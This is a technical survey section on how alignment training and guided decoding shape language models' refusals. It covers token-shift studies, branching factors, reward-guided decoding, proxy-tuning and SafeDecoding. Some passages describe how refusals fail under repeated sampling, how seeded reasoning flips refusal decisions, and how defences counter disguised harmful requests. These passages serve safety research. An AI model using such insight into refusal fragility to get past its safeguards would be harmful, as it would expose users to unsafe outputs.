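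*First Token Matters* reports that the refusal signal collapses at the start of the reasoning, which seems to conflict with Ri and colleagues' result. Yang and colleagues derived the signal from the attention components that contributed most to refusal in related chat models. While the models processed harmful prompts, the signal in the reasoning models stayed fairly close to the signal in the chat models. At the first generated token, it dropped only in the reasoning models. Relative to the signal's average size, the gap between the reasoning and chat models widened by 189% in the Llama pair and 100% in the larger Qwen pair, but by only 20% in the smaller Qwen pair.

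Part of the drop in the signal may reflect wording. These reasoning models open with "Okay" or "Alright" even when they later refuse, so a signal that partly represents refusal words would fall for that reason alone. In the Llama version, the signal also dropped on harmless prompts. A readout trained on a reasoning model's own outcomes, like Ri and colleagues', could still predict the likely decision from a different direction.

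What happens at the first token matters in any case. Yang and colleagues trained one artificial token to stand just before the response, leaving the model's other weights unchanged. The token reduced harmful answers from 37.3% to 2.2% in the Llama version and from 49.2% to 4.8% in the smaller Qwen version, though it also increased needless refusals. A token trained the same way to stand at the start of the prompt didn't reduce harmful answers.

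The written reasoning can also change whether the model refuses. When Reblitz-Richardson began GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning with an argument that a request was harmful, the model refused all seven harmless requests in the test, and arguments that a request was harmless reversed some refusals. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that refusal in a DeepSeek model depends on both the activations and the written chain of thought.

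### What a readout can't predict

Every run of a prompt on the same model starts from the same internal state, apart from rounding, so a readout taken at the end of the prompt gives every run the same score. If the model refuses that prompt 60% of the time, the readout might predict that rate, but not which runs will refuse.

A readout can still score well when tested across many prompts. Suppose a model makes the same decision on every run of a given prompt for 90% of prompts, and refuses half the time on the other 10%. A perfect readout would be right on every run of the first group and half the runs of the second, for 95% accuracy overall. High accuracy is therefore compatible with the flip rates of 18% to 28% that Larsen measured, since most prompts in those tests never flipped.

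This also helps to reconcile Ri and colleagues' result with Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that the outcome in GPT-OSS-20B was settled only gradually. Yamaguchi and colleagues used prompts chosen because the reasoning decided the outcome, while Ri and colleagues averaged over thousands of prompts, most of them presumably clearer. Even in Ri and colleagues' data, agreement after 20% of the reasoning doesn't show that the prompt settled the outcome, because the tokens sampled in that first fifth may have settled it.

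A clear refusal signal at the end of the prompt is good evidence that the weights favour refusing, but it doesn't rule out the rare failures that repeated sampling can expose.

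## What does alignment training change in a base model's word choices?

Alignment training changes a small share of a base model's word choices. The changed tokens are most common near the start of an answer, and most of them, such as "However", "Here" and "cannot", set its tone and direction. With the right prompt, a base model can produce much of the aligned behaviour, including refusals. But a few changed tokens can redirect a whole answer. Part of what training adds, especially in mathematics, also comes from deeper in the network than the final choice of words.

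### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. To test it, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on only 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen answers, without reinforcement learning. People rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time.

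Only 13 of the 1,000 examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests. The trained model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, including only six of the ten with malicious intent. So a few examples were enough to train the model to refuse some requests, but not to refuse reliably.

The word "superficial" is vague, and people on both sides of the debate have read it in different ways. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace it with a length:

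C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the weights θ

The program may contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of changes to the weights. The hypothesis is that many tasks that would need a very long program from scratch need only a short one given a pre-trained model. No algorithm can compute the shortest length, so the researchers searched for short programs and reported upper limits on it. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance.

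They also found that a model with only pre-training could need a program of megabytes or even gigabytes to reach its best scores, while a post-trained model needed a far shorter one. On this account, post-training makes an ability the model gained in pre-training easy to use. The tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, so the results don't directly cover refusal. But the choice between answering and refusing a request is a single bit of information, so a change that is tiny by this measure can still matter a great deal for safety.

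### Counting the tokens that change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the changes directly, in three steps:

1. The aligned model answers a prompt with greedy decoding.
2. At each position, the base model reads the prompt and the aligned model's answer so far, and ranks every possible next token.
3. The position counts as unshifted if the aligned model's token is also the base model's first choice, marginal if it is the second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.

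Across 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. The facts in an answer mostly came at unshifted positions. For example, in an answer about a dog breed, the tokens for "Chihuahua" and the details of its size were also the base model's top choices. The shifted tokens included "Thank", "However" and "Remember", but also "sorry", "cannot" and the first part of "apologize".

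Lin and colleagues call the shifted tokens stylistic and see them as strong support for the hypothesis. "Thank" is stylistic, but choosing "cannot" often commits the model to refusing. So even if a count that weights every position equally shows that training changes few tokens, the change in behaviour may still be large.

The 77.7% also doesn't mean that the base model would write most of the same answer by itself, because at every position it is continuing text that the aligned model has written. If the two models agreed on each token independently 77.7% of the time, they would have only an 8% chance of agreeing on ten tokens in a row. After the first disagreement, the base model could write a different answer.

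Ranks also don't show how much a token's probability changes. A position where training raises the top token's probability from 0.53 to 0.97 still counts as unshifted, so a rank comparison could miss the half a nat of divergence that Bach and colleagues measured late in Llama 3.1 8B's answers.

Alignment training changes word choices less as the answer goes on, much as refusal is concentrated in the first few words. From about the fifth token, the aligned model's chosen token ranks better than fifth on average among the base model's predictions. Towards the end of the answer, the base model's probability for the chosen token can approach 1.

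The share of positions that shift depends on the kind of training. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated the method on reasoning and mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers, shifted 5.5% of positions and left 78.9% unshifted. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, changed the base model's token probabilities much less, probably because reinforcement learning rewards answers the model itself generated and so mostly strengthens tokens to which the model already gave high probability.

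Even so, the few tokens that reinforcement learning changes can account for nearly all of its benefit. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. The team let the base model write, but took the next token from the trained model wherever the two models' probabilities differed by more than a set amount. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the base model's accuracy was 8.2% and the trained model's was 25.5%. Replacing 3.9% of the base model's tokens, about 38 per answer, raised its accuracy above 25%. When the trained model wrote instead, replacing about 29 tokens with the base model's choices lowered its accuracy to the base model's level.

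Another training method raised accuracy to 44.8%, and matching that took about 280 token replacements per answer. Higher accuracy therefore depended on changing more tokens, though still under 8% of the total. The experiment tested mathematics, where errors build up over a long solution, and a refusal can depend on far fewer tokens.

### Aligning a base model with a prompt

If a base model mostly lacks the right opening and style, a prompt might supply them. Lin and colleagues wrote a prompt that describes a helpful and responsible assistant and then gives three example questions and answers. In one example, a user asks for ways to torture a friend, and the assistant explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests something better. They put the same prompt, about 1,000 tokens long, in front of every question.

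ChatGPT graded the safety of answers to 200 harmful or provocative requests from 1 to 5. Llama-2-7B, a base model, scored 1.57 with a plain question template, 4.29 with the three examples and 4.97 with eight. Its aligned version scored 5.00. Decoding was always greedy and the base model's weights did not change, so its improvement came entirely from the prompt. The base model could already give safe answers but seldom did so with the plain template. Alignment training makes safe answers the default.

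Increasing the number of examples in the prompt from three to eight lowered Llama-2-7B's helpfulness score from 4.22 to 4.08. Lin and colleagues say that coding, mathematics and tasks in which a model acts as an agent may still require training. In another team's later tests, the same prompt failed on a small Qwen model, which tended to end its answer immediately.

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) gave base models hints about the content of the desired answer. The base models' answers were then as similar to an aligned model's answers as the aligned model's answers were to one another. This is good evidence of what a base model can write, but weaker evidence of what it would write without hints, because the hints give away part of the answer.

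Lake and colleagues also studied why aligned models' answers vary less. On disputed yes-or-no questions, the base version of Llama 2 usually took one side, which could change from one sample to the next. The aligned version more often covered both sides in a single, longer answer. Some of the variety across the base model's answers therefore appeared within each aligned answer, and most of what the aligned model left out was unhelpful.

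### Retraining only the final layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, measured how much of alignment the last step of the network can reproduce. That step multiplies the final activations *h* by a matrix of weights *W* to give the logits. The researchers froze the rest of the base model and added a trainable correction to this matrix:

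logits = (W + ΔW) h

They chose ΔW to minimise the KL divergence between the resulting token probabilities and the aligned model's. The base model therefore still computed the same activations for a given text, and only their conversion into token scores changed.

This layer is itself made of weights, about 131 million of them in Llama-2-7B, or 2% of the model. The experiment, which used greedy decoding throughout, therefore tests how deep alignment lies in the weights and doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of decoding.

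The table shows what share of the aligned model's improvement over its base model the new final layer reproduced, calculated from the published scores. Improvement in safety is the fall in harmful answers, and improvement in truthfulness is the rise in answers that were both true and informative.

| Model | Safety | Mathematics | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 53% | 94% |
| Llama-2-13B | 100% | 62% | 67% |
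| Mistral-7B | 93% | 25% | 74% |
| Qwen 3B | 100% | 38% | 74% |

For the two Llama-2 models together, the new layer reproduced all of the measured safety gain, 58% of the mathematics gain, and 78% of the truthfulness gain. Harmful answers fell from 66% to zero in the smaller model and from 80% to zero in the larger one, matching their aligned versions. Toxicity scores also fell to zero.

The perfect safety result warrants some caution because it rests on only 100 test requests, drawn from the same collection as the training requests. Zero failures in 100 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. Greedy decoding would also miss failures that sampling produces only occasionally on a given prompt. A model that refused every request would get the same harm score as one that refused only the harmful ones.

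Even so, a linear change can use only information already in the base model's activations, so they must contain enough to produce these refusals. This agrees with Reblitz-Richardson's finding that OLMo-3 could distinguish moral from neutral text before alignment training.

In one arithmetic problem, a customer buys three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen small cheesecakes at $55. The aligned model correctly answered $694, while the base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new final layer, the base model worked step by step and found the correct subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894. The new layer had taught the model to set out its work, which helped, but had not made its addition reliable.

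The new layer, a shallow correction, brought the base model's probabilities close to the aligned model's over roughly the first ten tokens, where training changes the probabilities most. A larger gap remained later in the answer.

Chen and colleagues then built a correction that needs only the base model's highest logits, not its activations. They trained it on the 7-billion-parameter model and attached it to the 13-billion-parameter one, where harmful answers fell from 80% to zero and accuracy in mathematics rose from 6.6% to 16.8%. It also restored most refusals in an aligned model that had lost them through fine-tuning, cutting harmful answers from 96% to 8%. An operator could run such a correction during decoding, but its values are learned in training, so it is one of the cases that don't fit clearly under either weights or decoding.

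*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions. In one task, the models judged whether statements were true, including some that contained a negation. Linear probes recovered the truth from every model's activations almost perfectly, but several base models' answers didn't reflect it. Post-training largely corrected those answers.

Laubrock located the repair by joining the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of the other. It was mainly in the weights of the middle layers. Post-training made models less accurate on average at a different task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text. In the two models that could be checked stage by stage, the early layers were responsible. These results support the idea that alignment mostly changes how a model uses what it already represents, but not that the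 change happens only at the final step or is always an improvement.

### How many next tokens remain plausible?

The decoder's influence depends on how many reasonable options the weights leave it. The branching factor measures this through entropy, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. At position t, the entropy is

Hₜ = −Σᵥ pₜ(v) ln pₜ(v)

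and the branching factor of an N-token answer is

B = exp[ (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N) / N ]

with the entropies averaged over answers that the model samples. If the model always had k equally likely options, B would be k.

Yang and colleagues found that alignment training cuts the branching factor two- to fivefold overall. In one series of models writing stories, supervised fine-tuning lowered it from 4.05 to 2.35, and either of two preference-training methods then lowered it to 2.17. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2, however, preference training lowered the branching factor more than supervised fine-tuning did.

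Base models also have fewer and fewer plausible options as they write, even when the prompt is a string of random characters. Replacing the beginning of the text with random tokens made the branching factor jump, but it usually fell again as the model continued, in both base and aligned models. Some of the narrowing therefore comes from a model conditioning on its own text, and alignment adds to it by lowering the branching factor at the start. This may also partly explain why token shifts fade later in an answer.

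### Letting a small aligned model supply some words

If alignment works by steering a base model into a narrow path that it already knows, a few well-placed words should have a similar effect. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, tested this with a small aligned model and a much larger base model:

1. The base model writes greedily for as long as its top token has a probability above a threshold, which was 0.3 or 0.4 in the main tests.
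2. When the probability falls below the threshold, the small aligned model supplies one word.
3. The base model continues from there. The small model also decides when the answer should end.

The threshold works because a base model's top token tends to have a low probability at the positions that alignment changes. With Llama-2-70B on school mathematics problems, the top token's probability was below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but these included more than 80% of the positions that alignment changed.

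The table gives average scores over 11 tests of reasoning and knowledge. The small model supplied about a tenth of the tokens.

| Models (large, small) | Large base model | Small aligned model | Large aligned model | Large base model with nudging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B, 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 56.7 | 57.9 |
| Gemma-2 (27B, 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 74.4 | 70.3 |
| OLMo (7B, 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 39.2 | 40.8 |

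Nudging matched the large aligned model in two families and came close in the third. GPT-4o also rated the nudged answers about as safe as the aligned models' answers. The benchmark results may slightly overstate how well nudging works, because Fei and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best for each family.

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3 and tracked the branching factor. Most of the inserted words came early, and the base model's branching factor fell as the answer went on. This shows that a few inserted words are enough to narrow a base model's later word choices, but not that training works the same way inside the network.

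Nudging leaves the base model's weights unchanged, but it still depends on alignment training because the inserted words come from an aligned model. Methods that combine several models' logits depend on trained weights in the same way. Nudging also doesn't intervene when the base model is confident in a compliant opening to a harmful request. If the base model gives that opening a probability of 0.6, which is above the threshold, nudging inserts no words from the aligned model to steer the response towards a refusal.

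### Does a low branching factor make decoding unimportant?

An aligned model has fewer word choices left, so it should be less sensitive to the decoding settings. Yang and colleagues checked this on science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. The table gives accuracy at four settings, and the last column gives the relative drop from the first to the fourth.

| Model | T = 0.6, top-p 0.9 | T = 0.6, no truncation | T = 1, top-p 0.9 | T = 1, no truncation | Relative drop |
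|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5% | 77.6% | 77.5% | 75.9% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 78.0% | 74.0% | 72.0% | 63.5% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.3% | 65.7% | 62.7% | 59.7% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0% | 61.5% | 57.5% | 50.5% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 54.0% | 53.5% | 47.0% | 37.0% | 31.5% |

At each size, the aligned models lost less accuracy than the base model. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 19.8%, which contradicts the paper's summary that decoding changes aligned models' results by less than 10%. It also lost slightly more than the 70-billion-parameter base model, so size matters here as well as alignment.

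The branching factor alone doesn't explain these differences. At the first setting, it was 1.31 for both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the large base model, which fits their similar drops in accuracy. But the DeepSeek model had a lower branching factor than Llama-3-70B-Instruct, 1.23 against 1.28, and still lost three times as much accuracy. The smaller base model had a branching factor of 1.35, so base and aligned models differed much less on this test than the two- to fivefold gap reported overall. The lower temperature and the five worked examples in each prompt probably narrowed the choices for all the models.

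Even a branching factor near 1 allows a great many answers, because the options multiply with each token. At 1.31 per token, a 200-token answer has an effective 1.31²⁰⁰ possibilities, or about 3 × 10²³. Most of them may differ only in wording, but some will contain a different reasoning step or conclusion.

The same is true of refusals. Take a first token that opens a refusal with probability 0.97 and a compliant answer with probability 0.03. The entropy is

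−0.97 ln 0.97 − 0.03 ln 0.03 = 0.135

and the branching factor at that position is exp(0.135), or only 1.14. By this measure the model has barely more than one option, yet it would start to comply about three times in every hundred answers. The table extends the calculation to other probabilities, assuming independent draws at temperature 1.

| Probability of a refusing first token | Branching factor, full distribution | Branching factor, top-p at 0.9 | Chance of at least one compliant opening in 100 untruncated draws |
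|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | almost 100% |
| 0.8 | 1.65 | 1.65 | almost 100% |
| 0.97 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 95% |
| 0.999 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 10% |

The third column matters because Yang and colleagues calculated their main branching factors with top-p at 0.9, which makes a model with a 3% failure rate look the same as one that never fails. Averaging over a whole answer hides the risk even without truncation. If only the first token of a 40-token refusal is uncertain, the branching factor for the answer is 1.003.

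The strong narrowing that alignment produces is therefore compatible with both the rare failures that repeated sampling finds and the much higher flip rates in Larsen's tests. The main branching-factor results come from exam questions, stories, news and similar tasks. An average over those tasks can be low even if the model is still close to an even choice on a disputed request, such as one for copyrighted text.

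## Can guided decoding replace alignment training?

Guided decoding can partly replace alignment training. It can make a model without preference training behave almost like one that has had it, and on some tests it does equally well. But nearly all guided decoders take their guidance from a second model already trained on preferences or refusals.

### The target that training and decoding share

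Preference training usually looks for the distribution π over complete answers y that maximises

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the reward, π_ref is the model before this training, and β sets the price of moving away from it. Writing both terms as sums and collecting them gives

β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*), with π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the total that makes the probabilities sum to one. The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best distribution.

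Suppose there are three possible answers, with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, multiplying each probability by exp(r) gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing by their sum gives new probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The average reward rises from 0.5 to 1.06, and the KL divergence from the reference distribution is 0.30 nats. Lowering β to 0.1 would put more than 99.9% of the probability on the third answer.

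Training changes the weights until the model produces something close to π*. A decoder can target the same distribution without changing the weights by applying the factor exp(r / β) during generation. In both cases, the formula only rescales the reference model's probabilities. If that model refuses with probability 0.001 and every other answer has a reward of zero, a refusal needs a reward of 6.9β to reach a probability of 50%.

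### Why the decoder has to look ahead

A decoder picks tokens, but the reward belongs to the complete answer. The exact rule for the next token v is

π*(v | text so far) ∝ π_ref(v | text so far) × E[exp(r / β)]

where the expectation covers all the ways in which the reference model might finish the answer after v. Computing it directly would mean writing out a large number of endings for every candidate token. The practical alternative is a value function, which predicts the final reward from an unfinished answer.

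*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) defines the value V of a partial answer as its average final reward and multiplies each token's probability by exp(V / β). The paper proves that this is the best rule for an objective that weighs reward against KL divergence one token at a time. It isn't quite the best rule for complete answers. The exact rule averages exp(reward / β) rather than the reward itself, so it gives more credit to an opening that occasionally leads to a very good answer.

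### Scoring unfinished answers

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, do without a value function and apply an ordinary reward model to the unfinished text:

1. The language model proposes its k most likely next tokens. In the main tests k was 10.
2. The program appends each candidate to the text so far, and the reward model scores the ten results.
3. Each candidate's total is its language-model score plus w times its reward, with w set to 1.5.
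4. The program keeps the candidate with the highest total and repeats.

On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, ARGS, which uses a reward model to guide decoding, raised the average reward by 19.6% over greedy decoding. On a smaller model, ARGS had an average reward of 5.98, compared with 5.88 after training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and 5.65 after direct preference optimisation (DPO). However, the same reward model guided the search and scored the results, which favours ARGS over DPO in particular. Increasing w, the weight given to the reward model, raised the average reward only up to a point, after which the average fell.

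The weakness is in step 2, because a reward model learns from complete answers and an unfinished one can mislead it. "The quickest way into a locked car is" might continue with a break-in method or with "to call a locksmith". Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) found in *GenARM* that ARGS did poorly on long answers, which often turned into gibberish as they went on. With GPT-4 as the judge and ties counted as half a win, ARGS won only 26.9% of comparisons with a DPO-trained model.

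Mudgal and colleagues train a value function, called a "prefix scorer", to guide decoding. The reference model answers a set of prompts, a reward model scores the complete answers, and the prefix scorer learns to predict each final score from every partial version of the answer. A variant learns from its own predictions instead, since the value of a partial answer must equal the average value after one more token. The decoder can then adjust every token's probability, or sample several blocks of tokens and keep the one with the highest predicted reward.

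Adjusting individual tokens barely improved helpfulness and harmlessness over the baselines. Choosing between blocks of tokens clearly beat PPO at the same KL divergence. Longer blocks worked better than shorter ones, and choosing the best of several complete answers worked better still. The scorer was probably the main limitation. Given two complete answers, it picked the one people preferred 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model it had learned from and 50% for guessing.

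GenARM builds the reward out of tokens from the start. Its reward model is itself a language model, π_r, and the reward of an answer is the sum of its log probabilities:

r(y) = Σₜ ln π_r(yₜ | earlier tokens)

Training on pairs of answers raises this sum for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The decoder then samples each token from

p(v) ∝ π_ref(v) × π_r(v)^(1/β)

which takes one run of each model. Xu and colleagues prove that a reward of this form can express any preference between complete answers. But it doesn't follow that sampling this way reaches π*, because the decoder rescales the probabilities at every token.

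The three-answer example shows how far off the rules can be. Suppose the first and third answers start with the same token and the second starts with a different one. The table shows the case where the value function and the reward model have learned the true rewards perfectly.

| Answer | Reference model | Exact target | Average-reward rule | GenARM's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (reward 0) | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
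| Second (reward 1) | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Third (reward 2) | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.48 |

The average-reward rule undervalues the shared opening because the reference model usually continues from it to the worst answer. GenARM's rule overvalues the opening because π_r strongly favours the third answer, regardless of how rarely the reference model reaches it.

In practice, GenARM performed about as well as DPO. It won 48.0% of their comparisons and lost 45.1%, a difference too small to separate them on 300 prompts. It generated 128 tokens in 7.3 seconds, while two methods that sample ahead before scoring took 87 and 131 seconds. But it saved no training at this size, because Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same preference data for both methods. GenARM also had to run two models to generate text, while DPO runs one.

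Guided decoding saves training compute when a small reward model steers a larger model. A 7-billion-parameter reward model steering a 70-billion-parameter model closed more than 70% of the win-rate gap between that model and its DPO-trained version. *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026) extend the approach to several preferences at once, so an operator can change the balance between them without retraining.

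### Adding and subtracting logits

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, turn the formula for π* round. Any fine-tuned model is the optimum for some reward, namely β ln(π_ft / π_ref), whatever method produced it. The difference between a small aligned model and its own base model can therefore serve as a reward for steering a much larger base model:

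ln p(v) = ln p_large base(v) + ln p_small aligned(v) − ln p_small base(v) + constant

*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses the same sum with logits, which gives the same probabilities after softmax. Suppose a large base model's logit for a refusing token is 1 below its logit for a complying one, so it refuses 27% of the time. If the small base model has the same gap, and the small aligned model's refusing logit is 3 above its complying logit, then alignment has raised the refusing logit by 4 relative to the complying one. Adding that shift to the large model puts its refusing logit 3 above its complying logit, and it refuses 95% of the time.

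Liu and colleagues applied the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 pair to the 70-billion-parameter base model, using greedy decoding. The table's last column shows what share of the gap between the 70B base and aligned models this method closed.

| Test | 70B base | 7B aligned, alone | 70B base with proxy-tuning | 70B aligned | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (win rate) | 3.7% | 82.5% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 97% |
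| School mathematics | 9.6% | 23.0% | 32.0% | 51.8% | 53% |
| Toxic answers (lower is better) | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3% | 55.9% | 59.2% | 68.3% | 65% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 53.9% | 81.3% | 85.1% | 79.6% | 121% |

Liu and colleagues found that guided decoding closes an average of 88% of the gap between the large base model and its aligned version, but the small aligned model alone already closes about 76%. On toxicity, the small model closes the whole gap by itself. In mathematics, guided decoding leaves nearly half of the gap, similar to what remained when Chen and colleagues retrained only the final layer.

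Mitchell and colleagues use a stricter scale, which measures improvement over the small aligned model instead of the large base model. On this scale, a large base model with a small model's alignment achieved nearly 70% of the large aligned model's improvement in factual accuracy and a smaller share of its improvement in helpfulness. A small base model with a large model's alignment mostly gained helpfulness. This supports the view that factual knowledge comes mainly from pre-training.

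Each token takes one run of the large model and one of each of the two small ones. Mitchell and colleagues made this about 2.5 times faster by having the small aligned model draft several tokens for the other models to check together. This is faster because the combination produces the same token as the small aligned model most of the time. They also mixed the differences from two small models, one trained to be helpful and one to be harmless, and found that changing the mixing weight moved the large model smoothly between the two aims.

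### Steering only the first tokens

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, aim at refusal alone. They noticed that when a disguised harmful request succeeds, tokens that could open a refusal are usually still among the model's top candidates. Their method raises the probability of those tokens:

1. Before deployment, the model answers 36 harmful requests several times. GPT-4 keeps the answers that refuse, and fine-tuning on these produces a more cautious copy, the "expert".
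2. At each step, the program takes the top k tokens of both models, increasing k until the two lists share a minimum number of tokens.
3. Each shared token gets the score p + α(p′ − p), where p is the original model's probability and p′ is the expert's. The program rescales the scores and picks a token by any ordinary rule.
4. After the first few tokens, the original model continues alone.

If the original model gives a complying token a probability of 0.8 and a refusing one 0.1, and the expert gives them 0.05 and 0.9, then α = 0.5 produces scores of 0.425 and 0.5. After rescaling, refusal has a probability of 54%. At α = 1, the formula returns the expert's probabilities for the shared tokens.

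The last step works because whether these models refuse depends heavily on how their response begins. It also adds negligible overhead and limits needless caution. Across five models, the method made six kinds of attack much less successful without making the models less helpful on ordinary requests.

Later versions change how the two models share control. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) uses a small expert model to draft tokens for the large one. How often the two models agree on these tokens indicates whether a request is harmless, so the method gives the expert more influence when agreement is low. *SafeThinker* (2026) argues that a shared list of candidate tokens can omit those the expert needs to refuse, so it gives the expert full control when the two models diverge sharply.

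### Searching hardest at the beginning

If the opening matters most, a search should concentrate its effort there. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) splits an answer into blocks, samples candidates for each block and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. It samples more candidates for earlier blocks, for example 6, 3, 2 and 1 across four blocks rather than 3 for each.

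One study compared several small models with the 405-billion-parameter Llama on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Its results for three versions of Llama 3.1 8B allow a fairly direct comparison between training and decoding.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary decoding, win rate | With adaptive search, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.0% | 71.1% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 64.6% | 84.3% |
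| After DPO as well | 70.9% | 84.8% |

Search alone improved the original model about as much as both stages of training did without search, and combining search and training worked best. The absolute figures are harder to believe. Pythia 6.9B, a much older base model, won 41.3% of its comparisons with the 405-billion-parameter model without any search, so the test may not separate strong models from weak ones well.

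The case for front-loading is also mixed. Reward scores varied most between candidates for the first block, and the variance had fallen by more than 75% by the fourth, so there is most to gain from early choices. But early scores were also the least reliable predictors of the final reward. On four models that used a related search method, front-loading beat an even schedule, which beat back-loading. For harmlessness in DeepSeek 7B, however, the average rewards were 0.23 for front-loading, 0.22 for back-loading and 0.20 for the even schedule.

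All searches of this kind cost extra computing time on every answer. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, reduce it by having a small model draft the candidates. To keep aiming at the large model's π*, they add a correction to each candidate's reward:

r(y) + β ln[ p_large(y) / p_small(y) ]

If even the chosen draft scores too low, the large model writes its own candidates. This cut waiting times by up to 28% on mathematics and science questions.

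*Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) reduces the preparation needed to steer a model's activations. An earlier method needed a value function trained with 349,000 prompts. The new method adds random noise to the final activations, scores the complete answers that result, and shifts the noise towards the patterns that earned high rewards. It found better answers than plain sampling did with the same number of samples, and because it scores only finished text, it avoids the problem ARGS had with scoring unfinished text.

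### Decoding on top of alignment training

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model already trained with DPO and argues that ordinary decoding fails to use some of what the model learned. Even a perfectly trained model keeps some of the reference model's tendencies. In the three-answer example, the target distribution still gives the second answer a higher probability than the third, even though the third has twice the reward.

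Their decoder compares the model after DPO with the same model before it. Among tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability, it picks the one with the largest

ln[ p_after DPO(v) / p_before DPO(v) ]

Applied to the three complete answers, this method picks the third, whose probability grew by a factor of 3.4. Without the probability limit, the decoder would pick rare tokens whose probability had grown by a large factor from near zero, and the text would become incoherent.

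A GPT-4 judge preferred the method to greedy decoding of the same DPO model in 71.5% of comparisons using the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model and 75.2% using the 13-billion-parameter one. The method also beat choosing the better of two sampled answers, which takes about the same compute, in roughly 65% of comparisons. With a smaller Llama model, human raters preferred it to greedy DPO 58.7% of the time. If the 502 human judgements were spread evenly over the four methods compared, the 95% interval for that figure is 50% to 67%.

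The method doesn't always help. With the smallest Qwen model and one of the preference datasets, it won only 44% of comparisons against greedy DPO. Results were also mixed for models trained with PPO, which doesn't produce the same informative gap between the two sets of probabilities. The method can improve on preference training but can't replace it, because it needs a model that has already had that training.

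### Borrowed weights

All the main methods leave the weights of the model that generates the answer unchanged, but each also relies on other trained weights. They therefore don't show that decoding alone can produce aligned behaviour.

| Method | Where the guidance comes from | Extra work while decoding |
|---|---|---|
| ARGS | A reward model | Scoring k unfinished answers per token |
| Controlled decoding | A prefix scorer trained from a reward model | Scoring every token, or several blocks |
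| GenARM | A language model trained on preferences | One run of that model per token |
| Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning | A small aligned model and its base | Two runs of small models per token |
| SafeDecoding | A copy fine-tuned to refuse | One run of the copy for each of the first few tokens |
| Adaptive blockwise search | A reward model | Several candidates per block |
| Alignment-aware decoding | The model's own DPO training | One run of the earlier version per token |

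In logit arithmetic and SafeDecoding, the aligned behaviour still comes from weights, but from those of a different model than the one being guided. If the "small" models in logit arithmetic are the same size as the large one and come from the same base, the two base terms in the formula cancel, leaving exactly the aligned model. SafeDecoding comes close to this because its expert has the same architecture and size as the model it guides, as *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) notes.

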